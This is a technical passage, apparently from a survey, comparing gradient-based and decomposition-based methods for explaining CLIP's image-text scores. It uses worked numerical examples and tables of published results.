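Their explanation needs a qualification. In the supplement to the 2025 conference version, Bousselham and colleagues describe tokens that receive high attention because they stabilize the network's internal computation, and report that the gradients for these tokens are close to zero. If the gradients were zero, their product with the attention weights would also be zero, and no artifact would appear. But a small gradient does not guarantee this. Attention spread evenly over ViT-B/16's 197 tokens would give each a weight of about 0.005. A background token with a weight of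 0.5 has a hundred times as much, so it outranks an object patch of average weight unless its gradient is less than a hundredth of the patch's.

Another problem is that clipping discards evidence against the text, but the zero point that defines such evidence is partly arbitrary. Each row of a head's attention weights sums to one, so adding the same vector to all the head's value vectors shifts its output by that vector, whatever the weights are. Changing the layer's output bias can cancel this shift exactly, which leaves every image's score unchanged. However, the gradients for all the attention weights in a row still shift by the same amount.

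Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two patches, and the gradients are 0.2 and −0.2. The patches then get relevances of 0.1 and 0. If the shift adds 0.3 to both gradients, the relevances become 0.25 and 0.05, and if it subtracts 0.3, both become zero. So three networks that compute identical scores would have different heatmaps.

The method also has no separate term for value vectors or MLPs, which enter only through the gradients. In the last layer this is a reasonable first-order approximation, because the gradient includes the value vector and the effect of the MLP that follows. Accumulating relevance across layers is harder to justify, because the gradient for an attention weight in an early layer already includes what later layers do with the information it passes on. Multiplying by the later layers' maps counts that part of the path again. The relevance matrix also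 stays the same when an MLP rewrites a token, as if the token's sources still mattered in the same proportions.

### Weighted accumulation

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, changed how the update combines old and new relevance. The original rule adds $\bar A R$ to $R$ without asking whether the attention output or the existing token matters more to the prediction. Their rule weights the two:

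$$R\leftarrow\alpha R+(1-\alpha)\bar A R,\qquad \alpha=\operatorname{avg}\!\left(\frac{(\nabla Y\odot Y)^+}{(\nabla Y\odot Y)^++(\nabla Y'\odot Y')^+}\right)$$

Here $Y$ holds the tokens before the attention step, $Y'$ holds the attention output before the residual addition, and $\nabla$ is the gradient of the prediction. Each row of $\bar A$ is scaled to sum to one. The average runs over all tokens and coordinates, so each layer has a single $\alpha$. Because $\alpha$ and the scaled $\bar A$ are both ratios, multiplying the score by a temperature no longer changes the map.

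Huang and colleagues tested this rule on the answers of a model they built, CLIPmapper, rather than on the CLIP score. CLIPmapper feeds the outputs of CLIP's frozen encoders into further transformer layers trained to answer questions or write captions. In removal tests on question answering, their method beat rollout on images and beat attention relevance on text, but they claimed no advantage over attention relevance on images.

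The rule would also need to be modified for plain CLIP. In the last layer, the attention outputs of the patch tokens do not affect the score, so their gradients $\nabla Y'$ are zero. The fraction inside the average is then one or undefined for every patch token. This pushes $\alpha$ towards one and gives almost no weight to this layer, where the class token receives its final information.

### LeGrad

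LeGrad, the method of Bousselham and colleagues, keeps the gradient and drops the attention weight. It also replaces the chain of matrix products with an average over layers. At each layer $l$, it treats the average of all tokens, $\bar z^{\,l}$, as if it were the image embedding and computes a provisional score $s^l$ against the text. With $H$ heads and $n$ patches, the relevance of patch $j$ is

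$$E_j=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{h,i,j}}\right)^{+}$$

The inner sums average over the heads and over all tokens $i$ that attend to patch $j$. LeGrad then rescales the map to the range 0 to 1. Each layer has its own score, so its gradient does not pass through later layers. This avoids double counting paths.

Dropping the attention weight changes what the map measures. Suppose a background patch has attention weight 0.5 and gradient 0.02, and an object patch has weight 0.01 and gradient 0.2. Attention relevance multiplies weight by gradient, giving 0.01 for the background and 0.002 for the object. LeGrad uses only the gradients, so it ranks the object higher. But the gradient measures how much the score would rise if the patch's attention weight increased, which may be a lot even if that weight is currently close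 to zero. LeGrad could therefore highlight the object without showing what produced the score. The provisional scores add to this doubt because they use an average of tokens, while CLIP's actual score uses the class token of the last layer.

LeGrad still clips negative gradients, so its zero point is as arbitrary as that of attention relevance. But clipping seems to help. When Bousselham and colleagues gradually reintroduced negative gradients on ViT-L/14, results on both positive and negative removal got worse at every step.

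For SigLIP, LeGrad applies the model's pooling step, in which a learned query attends to the patches, to the tokens of every layer. It computes a score from each pooled vector and differentiates that score with respect to the pooling weights $A_{\text{pool}}$ instead of the self-attention weights. For attention relevance, Bousselham and colleagues treated the pooling step as a decoder and restored the cross-attention rule, which CLIP does not need. They omitted the residual term because the pooling step has no residual connection.

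On SigLIP, all the methods they evaluated highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt, so removing the attention weight did not solve the problem. To fix this, they computed a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and blanked out every location where that map exceeded 0.8. This makes the heatmap cleaner but possibly less faithful. If those regions raise the score of every text, they belong in an explanation of the score, even though they do not help the model choose between texts.

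### Full LRP rules

Newer LRP rules address several of these faults by keeping negative relevance and propagating relevance through value vectors and MLPs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early LRP implementations for transformers omitted the MLP blocks. Current versions differ mainly in how they treat attention. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the rules of Ali and colleagues send relevance only through the values, while AttnLRP also sends it through the softmax to the queries and keys. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) states that AttnLRP gives each factor in the product of attention weights and values half the incoming relevance.

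*LibraGrad* compared both sets of rules with attention relevance on CLIP-H, a large CLIP image encoder. The model had been fine-tuned to classify ImageNet, so the maps explain class outputs rather than similarity to a text. Higher is better in the first two columns, and the last column measures how far the sum of the relevances is from the output.

| Method on CLIP-H | Segmentation AP | Deletion score | Completeness error |
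|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 37.8 | 28.0 | – |
| Input times gradient | 36.8 | 31.4 | 1.3 |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 38.1 | 34.4 | 15.4 |
| AttnLRP | 50.9 | 46.7 | 2.9 |
| Attention relevance | 55.9 | 51.0 | – |
| Attention relevance, corrected gradients | 76.2 | 58.1 | – |

Attention relevance did better than either LRP variant, despite its weaker theoretical basis. Conserving the output did not guarantee a good map, since input times gradient had the smallest conservation error of the three methods measured but localized objects slightly worse than a random map.

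The largest gain came from correcting the gradients, which suggests that distorted gradients account for much of the weakness of attention relevance, at least on the fine-tuned model. *LibraGrad* treats the attention weights, the gates in the activation functions and the divisor in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass, much as LRP variants do. In ablations on another model, EVA2-S, layer normalization appears to matter most. For text prompts, *LibraGrad* offers only a visual comparison on EVA2-CLIP, with prompts such as "spoons and forks". Its method localizes the objects better than the alternatives shown.

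## Splitting the image embedding into layers, heads and patches

Embedding decomposition writes the image embedding as a sum of vectors, one for each pair of attention head and patch, and compares each vector with the text. The resulting numbers, plus a remainder that belongs to no patch, add up to the CLIP score, whereas the relevances that attention relevance assigns to patches do not. The decomposition takes one forward pass and no gradients. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the algebra for language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Gandelsman and colleagues applied it to CLIP's vision transformers.

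### Unrolling the residual stream

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the class token's final state is its starting value plus everything the layers added:

$$z^{L}_{0}=z^{0}_{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}a^{l}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m^{l}$$

Here $a^l$ is the output of layer $l$'s attention step for the class token, and $m^l$ is the output of the layer's MLP. In ViT-B/16 the sum has 25 terms: the starting vector, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

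This step is exact. The layers are non-linear functions of their inputs, but the formula uses only their outputs, which the forward pass has already computed. It therefore shows what each layer added to the class token, but not why. The starting vector is the same for every image, so it carries no information about any particular one.

### Splitting attention over heads and tokens

The MLP outputs stay whole at this stage, but the attention outputs split further. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs and multiplies them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its own block, and adding the results. Each head therefore acts independently and adds its own vector to the residual stream.

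Each head's output is in turn a weighted sum of value vectors, one per token. If $W_V^{l,h}$ is the head's value matrix and $W_O^{l,h}$ its block of the output matrix, their product $W_{VO}^{l,h}=W_O^{l,h}W_V^{l,h}$ takes a token directly to what the head writes. Ignoring bias vectors,

$$a^{l}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{n}x_i^{l,h},\qquad x_i^{l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}\big(z_i^{l-1}\big)$$

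The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ transforms the representation of token $i$, and the attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ scales the result before it is added to the class token. The weight is never negative, so any negative contribution to the score comes from the transformed representation.

The projection $P$ into the shared image-text space is linear, so it applies to each term separately. Leaving the final layer normalization aside for the moment, the contribution of token $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$ is

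$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,x_i^{l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}\big(z_i^{l-1}\big)$$

With 12 layers, 12 heads and 197 tokens, ViT-B/16 has 28,368 of these vectors for every image.

### From vectors to shares of the score

The contributions form a three-way table, and summing over different indices answers different questions:

$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}=\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{\text{layer}}^{l}=\sum_{i,h}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{\text{patch}}^{i}=\sum_{l,h}c_{i,l,h}$$

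All these vectors have the same length as the text embedding and lie in the same space, so a dot product can compare any of them with a text. With $e_t$ as before the text embedding scaled to length one, the CLIP score is

$$s(I,t)=\frac{1}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert}\Big(\sum_{i,l,h}\langle c_{i,l,h},e_t\rangle+r\Big)$$

where $r$ collects the dot products of the starting class token and the MLP outputs with the text. Each term of the sum, divided by the length of the image embedding, is a share of the score. For a heatmap, one sums the shares over layers and heads and draws the total for each patch at its place on the grid.

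Changing the text changes only $e_t$, so one forward pass gives maps for any number of prompts. Subtracting the map for "a photo of a cat" from the map for "a photo of a dog" splits the difference between the two scores in the same way.

The patch shares do not quite add up to the whole score. The remainder $r$ has no location in the image, because the MLP outputs in it come from the class token alone. The terms with $i=0$, in which the class token attends to itself, have no location either. Gandelsman and colleagues still write the image embedding as the sum of the token contributions alone. They justify this approximation with ablations showing that the MLP terms and the class token's own terms have little direct effect on classification.

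### An example with a dog and grass

Our example network has one layer, two heads and two image patches, one showing a dog and the other grass. The text is "a photo of a dog". Each patch has a text-aligned value in each head, which is the dot product of the text embedding with what the head would write if it attended only to that patch. We assume these values are already divided by the embedding's length and the remainder $r$ is zero.

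Head 1 gives the dog an attention weight of 0.6 and the grass 0.2, with text-aligned values of 0.5 and −0.5. Head 2 gives the dog 0.2 and the grass 0.6, with values of −1.0 and 0.4. In both heads, the remaining 0.2 of the attention goes to the class token, which adds zero.

| | Dog | Grass | Head's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 × (−1.0) = −0.20 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.04 |
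| Patch's share | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The score is 0.24 whether one adds up the heads or the patches. Head 1 contributes most of it, and the grass contributes more than the dog, although the text mentions only the dog. From the same four numbers, one could correctly draw a heatmap of head 1 that highlights the dog and a heatmap of the whole network that highlights the grass slightly more.

A total can also be small because large terms cancel, so a small total doesn't mean that a head is unimportant. Head 2's share of 0.04 is the sum of 0.24 from the grass and −0.20 from the dog. Because some terms are negative, a "share" can also exceed 100% of the score. The dog's contribution through head 1 is 0.30, which is 125% of the score.

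### Layer normalization

Because the final layer normalization is not linear, normalizing the terms one by one and adding them up would not give the right embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues solve this by taking its statistics from the forward pass. Once the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ are known for an image, the operation is a multiplication followed by the subtraction of a constant:

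$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\odot x-\Big(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sigma}-\beta\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\sigma$ includes the small number that prevents division by zero. The multiplication applies to each term separately, so it can be absorbed into $P$. The constant belongs to no term in particular, and Gandelsman and colleagues divide it equally among the attention terms. With $N=LH(n+1)$ terms, the corrected contribution is

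$$\tilde c_{i,l,h}=P\left[\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\odot x_i^{l,h}-\frac{1}{N}\Big(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sigma}-\beta\Big)\right]$$

These vectors, together with the rescaled starting token and MLP outputs, add up exactly to the image embedding. The normalizations inside the network don't require this rescaling, because they apply to each layer's input and the decomposition starts from the layer's output.

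The equal split is a convention. It gives every patch the same amount, so it does not change how the patches rank. But it can turn a slightly positive share slightly negative, which means the sign of a small share means little.

Elhage and colleagues note that subtracting a vector's mean from its coordinates is a fixed linear operation, so one can instead subtract each term's own mean. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP by changing the weights so that each head's output has a mean of zero. The total is the same as with the equal split, but the individual terms differ, and here the order of the patches can change too.

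Suppose a head adds 1 to every coordinate of the class token when it attends to the dog. The normalization removes this addition, so it cannot affect the score. Subtracting each term's own mean also leaves the dog's share unchanged. Splitting the correction equally among the terms instead leaves almost all of the added vector in the dog's term and spreads the rest of the correction over the others. Subtracting each term's own mean therefore seems the better choice, although the two methods differ noticeably only if the heads' outputs have a large component along the all-ones vector.

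### Why a share does not predict the effect of removal

Removing a contribution from the final sum changes the standard deviation in the layer normalization and the length of the embedding. The score depends on dividing by both, so a share of 0.30 is not the amount by which the score would fall without that contribution.

For CLIP, the embedding's length matters more than $\sigma$. Dividing by $\sigma$ rescales all of the embedding except the part that comes from $\beta$, and the cosine cancels this rescaling when it divides by the embedding's length. In the dog-and-grass example, suppose the embedding has length one, with a component of 0.24 along the text and one of 0.971 at right angles to it. Suppose also that the dog's term in head 1 contributes 0.30 to the first component and 0.50 to the second. Removing this term leaves components of −0.06 and 0.471. Subtracting the term's share of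 0.30 from the original score predicts a score of −0.06, but the actual score is −0.13 because the remaining embedding has a length of only 0.475.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of error in the language model GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, it compared the contribution computed using a fixed normalization scale to the change in the output when the head's vector was subtracted and the result normalized again. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average difference was 49% of the average size of the true effect. It fell to zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalization, so the fixed scale accounts for the whole error. The figure for CLIP could be higher or lower, since its score also involves the length of the embedding.

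Within one image, all patches, heads and texts share the same $\sigma$ and the same length, so neither divisor changes which patch has the larger share or which class scores highest. The divisors do matter when comparing shares between images.

### Direct effects and the last writer

Removing a head from the network, instead of from the final sum, would also change the input to all later layers. The decomposition leaves out these indirect effects, so it credits whichever component wrote to the class token last, even if an earlier layer did most of the computation.

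If a head reads information about a dog from the token at a grass patch, the decomposition assigns that contribution to the grass patch. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) state in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* that the token in each term is a token at the input of that head, not a piece of the original image. The sum over tokens is exact, but a heatmap of the terms still relies on the usual assumption that each token represents its own patch.

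Direct contributions can also cancel between layers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons in language models erase information by reading it from the residual stream and writing its negative. If this happens on CLIP's class token, the decomposition would show a large positive contribution from one layer and a large negative one from a later layer, even though the information doesn't reach the output.

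### Following neurons and directions

One can trace the contributions further back, because the tokens that a head reads are themselves sums of earlier outputs. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, did this for the neurons in the MLPs. A neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has an activation $p_i^{l,n}$ on each token $i$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w^{l,n}$ to the token. Later heads then carry the vector to the class token. Ignoring layer normalization, the total over these paths is

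$$\phi_n^{l}=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{n_p}\big(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

where $n_p$ is the number of patches. The first bracket depends on the image, and the second only on the network's weights. The authors call $\phi_n^l$ the neuron's second-order effect. It is a part of the later heads' contributions, so adding it to them would count it twice. It also omits longer paths, and any influence the neuron has on where later heads attend.

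In ViT-B/32, each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Replacing all second-order effects in layer 9 with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while replacing the neurons' actual activations with averages left it at 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to later layers, which can compensate for missing information. Removing the source of a path can therefore have a smaller effect than the path's contribution to the score in the intact network would suggest.

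Gentile and colleagues divide each head instead of tracing its inputs. They apply a singular value decomposition to $W_{VO}$, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple maps. Each map measures how far a token points in one direction $u_j$ and writes a proportional amount in another direction $v_j$. If $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the map, the contribution of a token through a head becomes

$$c_{i}=\alpha_i\sum_{j}\sigma_j\,\langle u_j,\mathrm{LN}(z_i)\rangle\,P v_j$$

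Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs of directions. They are computed from the weights alone, without images, so they don't depend on the choice of dataset as a summary of the head's outputs would. How much each pair contributes to a particular score still depends on the image, through the attention weights and the tokens.

### Transformers trained without text

The sum over layers, heads and tokens does not depend on CLIP's training, so it also works for other vision transformers. Applying it to them is harder because some have more complicated architectures, and their embeddings do not lie in a space shared with text.

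Balasubramanian and colleagues address the first with an algorithm, RepDecompose, that derives the sum automatically. It works backwards from the final embedding through the recorded computation, splits the result of each linear operation into the parts that went into it, and stops at non-linear operations. Like Gandelsman and colleagues, it treats layer normalization as linear with a fixed scale, and it divides means and bias vectors equally among the terms. It cuts the computation at the input of every component so that only direct contributions remain. It handles Swin, whose attention works within windows of the image, and MaxViT, which mixes attention with convolutions, although it does not split MaxViT's convolutional blocks.

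For the second obstacle they train a linear map $f_j$ for each component $j$, which carries its contribution $c_j$ into CLIP's space. The training loss is

$$\mathbb E\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_j f_j(c_j),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_j\lVert f_j^{\top}f_j-I\rVert_F$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's embedding of the same image. The first part pulls the sum of the mapped contributions towards CLIP's embedding. The second keeps each map close to a rotation, so that a component which mainly encodes shape still does so after mapping.

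The contributions add up exactly to the model's own embedding, but after they are mapped, their sum only approximates CLIP's embedding. For DeiT, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, the average cosine similarity between the mapped sum and CLIP's embedding was 0.83.

DeiT's classifier has a vector for each class, so it can also be used to check whether components keep their meaning when mapped to CLIP's space. Balasubramanian and colleagues found the ten classes that best described each component before and after mapping. On average, 18.5% of the classes were the same, compared with 8% when all components shared a single map. Separate maps therefore help, but most of the classes still changed. Someone who only wants to explain DeiT's class scores can avoid this problem by taking the dot product of each component with the class vectors instead of mapping it to CLIP's space.

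### CLIP's ResNet encoders

The decomposition is hard to apply to CLIP's convolutional encoders for a different reason. These encoders are ResNets, which also add each block's output to a running sum but apply a ReLU after every addition. The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and whether a number is negative depends on all the terms in the sum. The final state is therefore not the sum of the blocks' outputs.

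Only the last step of these encoders can be split. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, use the fact that CLIP's ResNets end with an attention layer, which pools the grid of convolutional features into one vector. A class token, which starts as the average of all $K$ grid positions, attends to the grid and becomes the image embedding. Each position has one activation per channel of the last convolutional block, and Bu and Gandelsman call these channels neurons. The embedding is then a sum over neurons, heads and positions:

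$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{K}\alpha_i^{h}\,z_{i,n}\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row of the head's matrix that belongs to that neuron. There is no layer normalization in this formula, so the fixed scale and the split constant are unnecessary.

Bu and Gandelsman report that each neuron-head pair writes in a single direction. Replacing every pair's contribution with its main direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7% in the RN50x16 model, while using one direction per neuron lowered it to 66.9%. Each pair has a single direction because the vector $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ in the formula is the same for every image and position, and only its coefficient changes. A neuron's total combines the different vectors of all the heads, so one direction cannot capture it fully.

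Keeping the same 20% of neuron-head pairs for all images and replacing the rest with their averages reduced accuracy by only about 5%. This sparsity is an empirical finding and does not follow from the algebra. The pairs are also a finer unit than heads or neurons. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its pairing with one head responded most strongly to clothing with butterflies on it. Many pairs still respond to several unrelated things.

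The ResNet version does not show how the earlier blocks produced the features. Its map is also coarser because these encoders shrink the image by a factor of 32, compared with 16 in ViT-B/16.

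## What the two methods compute in common and where they part

Attention relevance multiplies each attention weight by a gradient. Embedding decomposition multiplies it by a transformed patch token and compares the result with the text. In the last attention layer, the two methods give nearly equal values. The derivation below follows from the formulas published in the two papers, though neither paper includes it.

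### The shared term

Let $\alpha_i^h$ be the weight with which the class token attends to token $i$ in head $h$ of the last layer. The text-aligned value of that token is

$$u_i^h=\frac{1}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert}\big\langle P\,W_{VO}^{h}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i^{L-1}),\,e_t\big\rangle$$

with the scale of the final layer normalization absorbed into $P$. Suppose that the length of the image embedding, the statistics of the final normalization and all other terms of the sum stay fixed. The score is then linear in the attention weights, so

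$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i^h}=u_i^h,\qquad \alpha_i^h\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i^h}=\alpha_i^h u_i^h=\frac{\langle c_{i,L,h},\,e_t\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert}$$

Attention relevance computes the product on the left, then removes negative values. The expression on the right is the share of the score that the decomposition assigns to that head and token. In the dog-and-grass example, head 1 attends to the dog with weight 0.6, and the dog's text-aligned value is 0.5. The gradient is therefore 0.5, and both methods start from 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

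By default, Towhee uses only the last layer of ViT-B/16, so the heatmap comes only from these products and the corrections below.

### What breaks the equality

In a real model, changing an attention weight also changes the length of the image embedding, and the cosine divides by that length. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give the gradient of a cosine with respect to one of its two vectors. For the CLIP score it is

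$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial M_{\text{image}}}=\frac{e_t-s\,e_I}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}\rVert}$$

This is the text direction with its part along the image embedding removed. Gradient times weight then becomes

$$\alpha_i^h\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i^h}=\frac{\langle c_{i,L,h},e_t\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}\rVert}-s\,\frac{\langle c_{i,L,h},e_I\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}\rVert}$$

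The first term is the contribution's share of the score, and the second is $s$ times its share of the embedding's length. In the example, the dog's term in head 1 adds 0.30 along the text direction and 0.50 at right angles to it, so its share of the embedding's length is 0.56. With a score of 0.24, gradient times weight is $0.30-0.24\times0.56$, or about 0.17 instead of 0.30.

These corrected values sum to zero over all terms of the embedding, because the shares of the score sum to $s$ and the shares of the length sum to one. A contribution's value is positive only if its share of the score exceeds $s$ times its share of the length. If all patches contribute the same vector and nothing else contributes, every value is zero. Attention relevance would then give a blank map however high the score, because increasing the attention to any one patch would only lengthen the embedding.

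The final layer normalization adds less to the discrepancy. Rescaling the embedding doesn't change the cosine, so the derivative of the normalization's divisor affects the gradient only through the learned shift $\beta$. The gradient also subtracts each term's own mean, as Gentile and colleagues do in their decomposition, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues divide the correction equally among the terms.

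The last MLP takes the class token as input after the attention step, so changing an attention weight also affects the score through the MLP's output. The gradient includes this effect, while the decomposition leaves it in the remainder that is not assigned to any patch.

In earlier layers the two quantities can differ much more. A change to the class token there alters the queries of later heads, the values they read from the class token itself, and the output of every later MLP. The gradient includes these indirect effects as well as the direct effect on the final class token, while the decomposition includes only the direct effect. Attention from one patch to another has no direct effect on the final class token, so the decomposition omits it, but attention relevance includes it.

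Treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass, as Ali and colleagues do in their LRP variant, removes these differences. In the last layer, holding the embedding's length, the normalization's divisor and the last MLP's output constant makes gradient times weight equal to the decomposition's share, provided the decomposition subtracts each term's own mean. An earlier layer also requires holding the outputs of all later layers constant. The decomposition of the attention terms is therefore equivalent to attention times gradient in a network whose indirect paths have been cut.

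### Four ways to use the term

LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP use the same ingredients. The table compares the four methods in the dog-and-grass example, which has one layer and ignores the corrections above. The table also omits the final rescaling of the maps and LeGrad's use of averaged tokens. In the table, $\lambda_i$ is Grad-ECLIP's spatial weight.

| Method | Value at patch $i$ | Negative values | Dog | Grass |
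|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding decomposition | $\sum_h \alpha_i^h u_i^h$ | Kept | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Attention relevance | $\frac1H\sum_h(\alpha_i^h u_i^h)^+$ | Cut in each head | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| LeGrad | $\frac1H\sum_h(u_i^h)^+$ | Cut in each head | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Grad-ECLIP | $\lambda_i\big(\sum_h u_i^h\big)^+$ | Cut after summing | 0 | 0 |

The decomposition ranks the grass above the dog, but attention relevance reverses the order. The dog's terms are 0.30 in head 1 and −0.20 in head 2, and the grass's are −0.10 and 0.24. Attention relevance sets negative terms to zero and then averages over heads, which gives 0.15 for the dog and 0.12 for the grass. Setting negative terms to zero causes the reversal because it removes a larger negative term from the dog than from the grass. Averaging alone would leave the grass ahead, since the signed terms average to 0.05 for the dog and 0.07 for the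 grass.

LeGrad also ranks the dog first, but without considering how much attention each patch received. Bousselham and colleagues justify using the gradient alone with a first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates how the score responds to a small change in the attention map. Attention relevance in effect uses the same expansion to estimate the result of a large change, removing the whole attention weight.

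### Grad-ECLIP and its single head

Grad-ECLIP first appeared in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024). Zhao and colleagues approximate the score as a weighted sum of the channels of the class token's attention output $o_{\text{cls}}$. They choose the weights so that the approximation has the same gradient as the score. The heatmap is

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{i,c}\Big),\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o_{\text{cls},c}},\qquad \lambda_i=\Phi(q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_i)$$

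where $v_{i,c}$ is channel $c$ of the patch's value vector, and $\Phi$ rescales the query-key similarities of all positions to the range 0 to 1. The channels of all heads enter one sum, so supporting and opposing heads can cancel before the ReLU. If $\lambda_i$ were each head's own softmax weight, the formula would give the last layer's decomposition with negative totals set to zero, or 0.10 and 0.14 in the example.

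Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax with rescaling because softmax made the maps too sparse. Suppose three patches have similarities of 10, 5 and 0, already divided by the usual constant. Softmax gives the first patch over 99% of the attention and the second less than 1%, while rescaling gives the three patches 1, 0.5 and 0. The heatmaps looked like raw attention when they used softmax weights, and had more noise around object edges and in the background when they used no spatial weights.

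However, CLIP did not use the rescaled weights to compute its score. Half the weight being on the second patch means that the patch's key resembles the query, but it is little indication of how much of the patch's value reached the class token.

Grad-ECLIP also runs the attention step with a single head instead of the original twelve. Its similarity for a patch is then the sum of the twelve heads' scaled similarities, divided by $\sqrt{12}$. If all the heads give a patch the same similarity, the result is about 3.5 times that value. The single softmax is then much sharper, which may explain part of the sparsity. If only one head gives a patch a high similarity, the other eleven can outweigh it.

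In the example, the method sums each patch's text-aligned values across heads with equal weight. The dog gets $0.5-1.0=-0.5$ and the grass $-0.5+0.4=-0.1$, so the ReLU sets both to zero. A real photograph would usually have some patches with positive sums, but the example shows what the method loses by discarding each head's attention. The dog raises the score mainly because head 1, where the dog's value is positive, attends to it three times as strongly as head 2 does.

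Zhao and colleagues found that individual heads highlighted different regions. Maps from the original heads included some of the object's surroundings, while maps from the single head focused on the named object. They suggest that separate heads help the model encode context. If so, an explanation of CLIP's score should include that context, and a map focused on the object may omit something the model relied on.

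The formula also applies to earlier layers, but Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer for images. In removal tests on MSCOCO image retrieval, the insertion area minus the deletion area fell from 0.033 with one layer to −0.147 with all twelve. They attribute the drop to noise from lower layers, which contain less semantic information.

### Does cutting negatives help?

Removing negative values improved LeGrad's results in the removal tests of Bousselham and colleagues, even though it discards information in the dog-and-grass example. On ViT-L/14, the area for negative removal improved from 52.01 to 54.48 and the area for positive removal from 16.80 to 15.23. On ViT-H/14, negative removal improved from 60.28 to 61.72, while positive removal stayed at 18.26.

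These results may not carry over to attention relevance. A patch with almost no attention can have a large negative gradient, which means that attending to it more would lower the score. Subtracting that gradient would penalize the patch for an effect it has not had. Attention relevance multiplies the gradient by the attention weight, which already makes such values small, so it has less to gain from clipping.

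Evidence from other models shows that the sign of the gradient is useful, which is a separate matter from whether to keep negative values. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) removed the input with the largest absolute explanation weight and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the weight's sign implied. The table gives the share of cases in which it moved the other way, on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AgNews) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

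| Explanation weight | Yelp | AgNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Using either the size or the sign of the gradient reduced the errors, and using both reduced them the most. Taking the absolute value is a worse mistake than clipping, because it presents evidence against the prediction as evidence for it. The experiment did not compare clipped maps with signed sums, and none of the models was CLIP. Liu and colleagues found more errors in deeper networks, so the error rates on CLIP could be higher.

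### What the score consists of and what raised it

The decomposition splits the score into contributions from each patch, in the example 0.10 from the dog and 0.14 from the grass. The relevances, 0.15 for the dog and 0.12 for the grass, show which patches at least one head used as evidence for the text. Someone who wants to know whether CLIP found any sign of a dog in the dog patch may prefer the relevances, because the decomposition's total for that patch doesn't show the 0.30 from head 1.

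To say what raised the score, one has to compare it with what it would have been otherwise. If a patch were missing from the last attention layer, the softmax would divide its attention among the remaining tokens. In the linear case, the score would fall by

$$\sum_h\frac{\alpha_i^h}{1-\alpha_i^h}\Big(u_i^h-\sum_j\alpha_j^h u_j^h\Big)$$

The effect of removing a patch depends on how far its value is above or below the head's average. Removing the dog would lower the score by 0.19, and removing the grass would lower it by 0.365. The grass raised the score more, which is consistent with the decomposition's ranking, but neither method gives these amounts.

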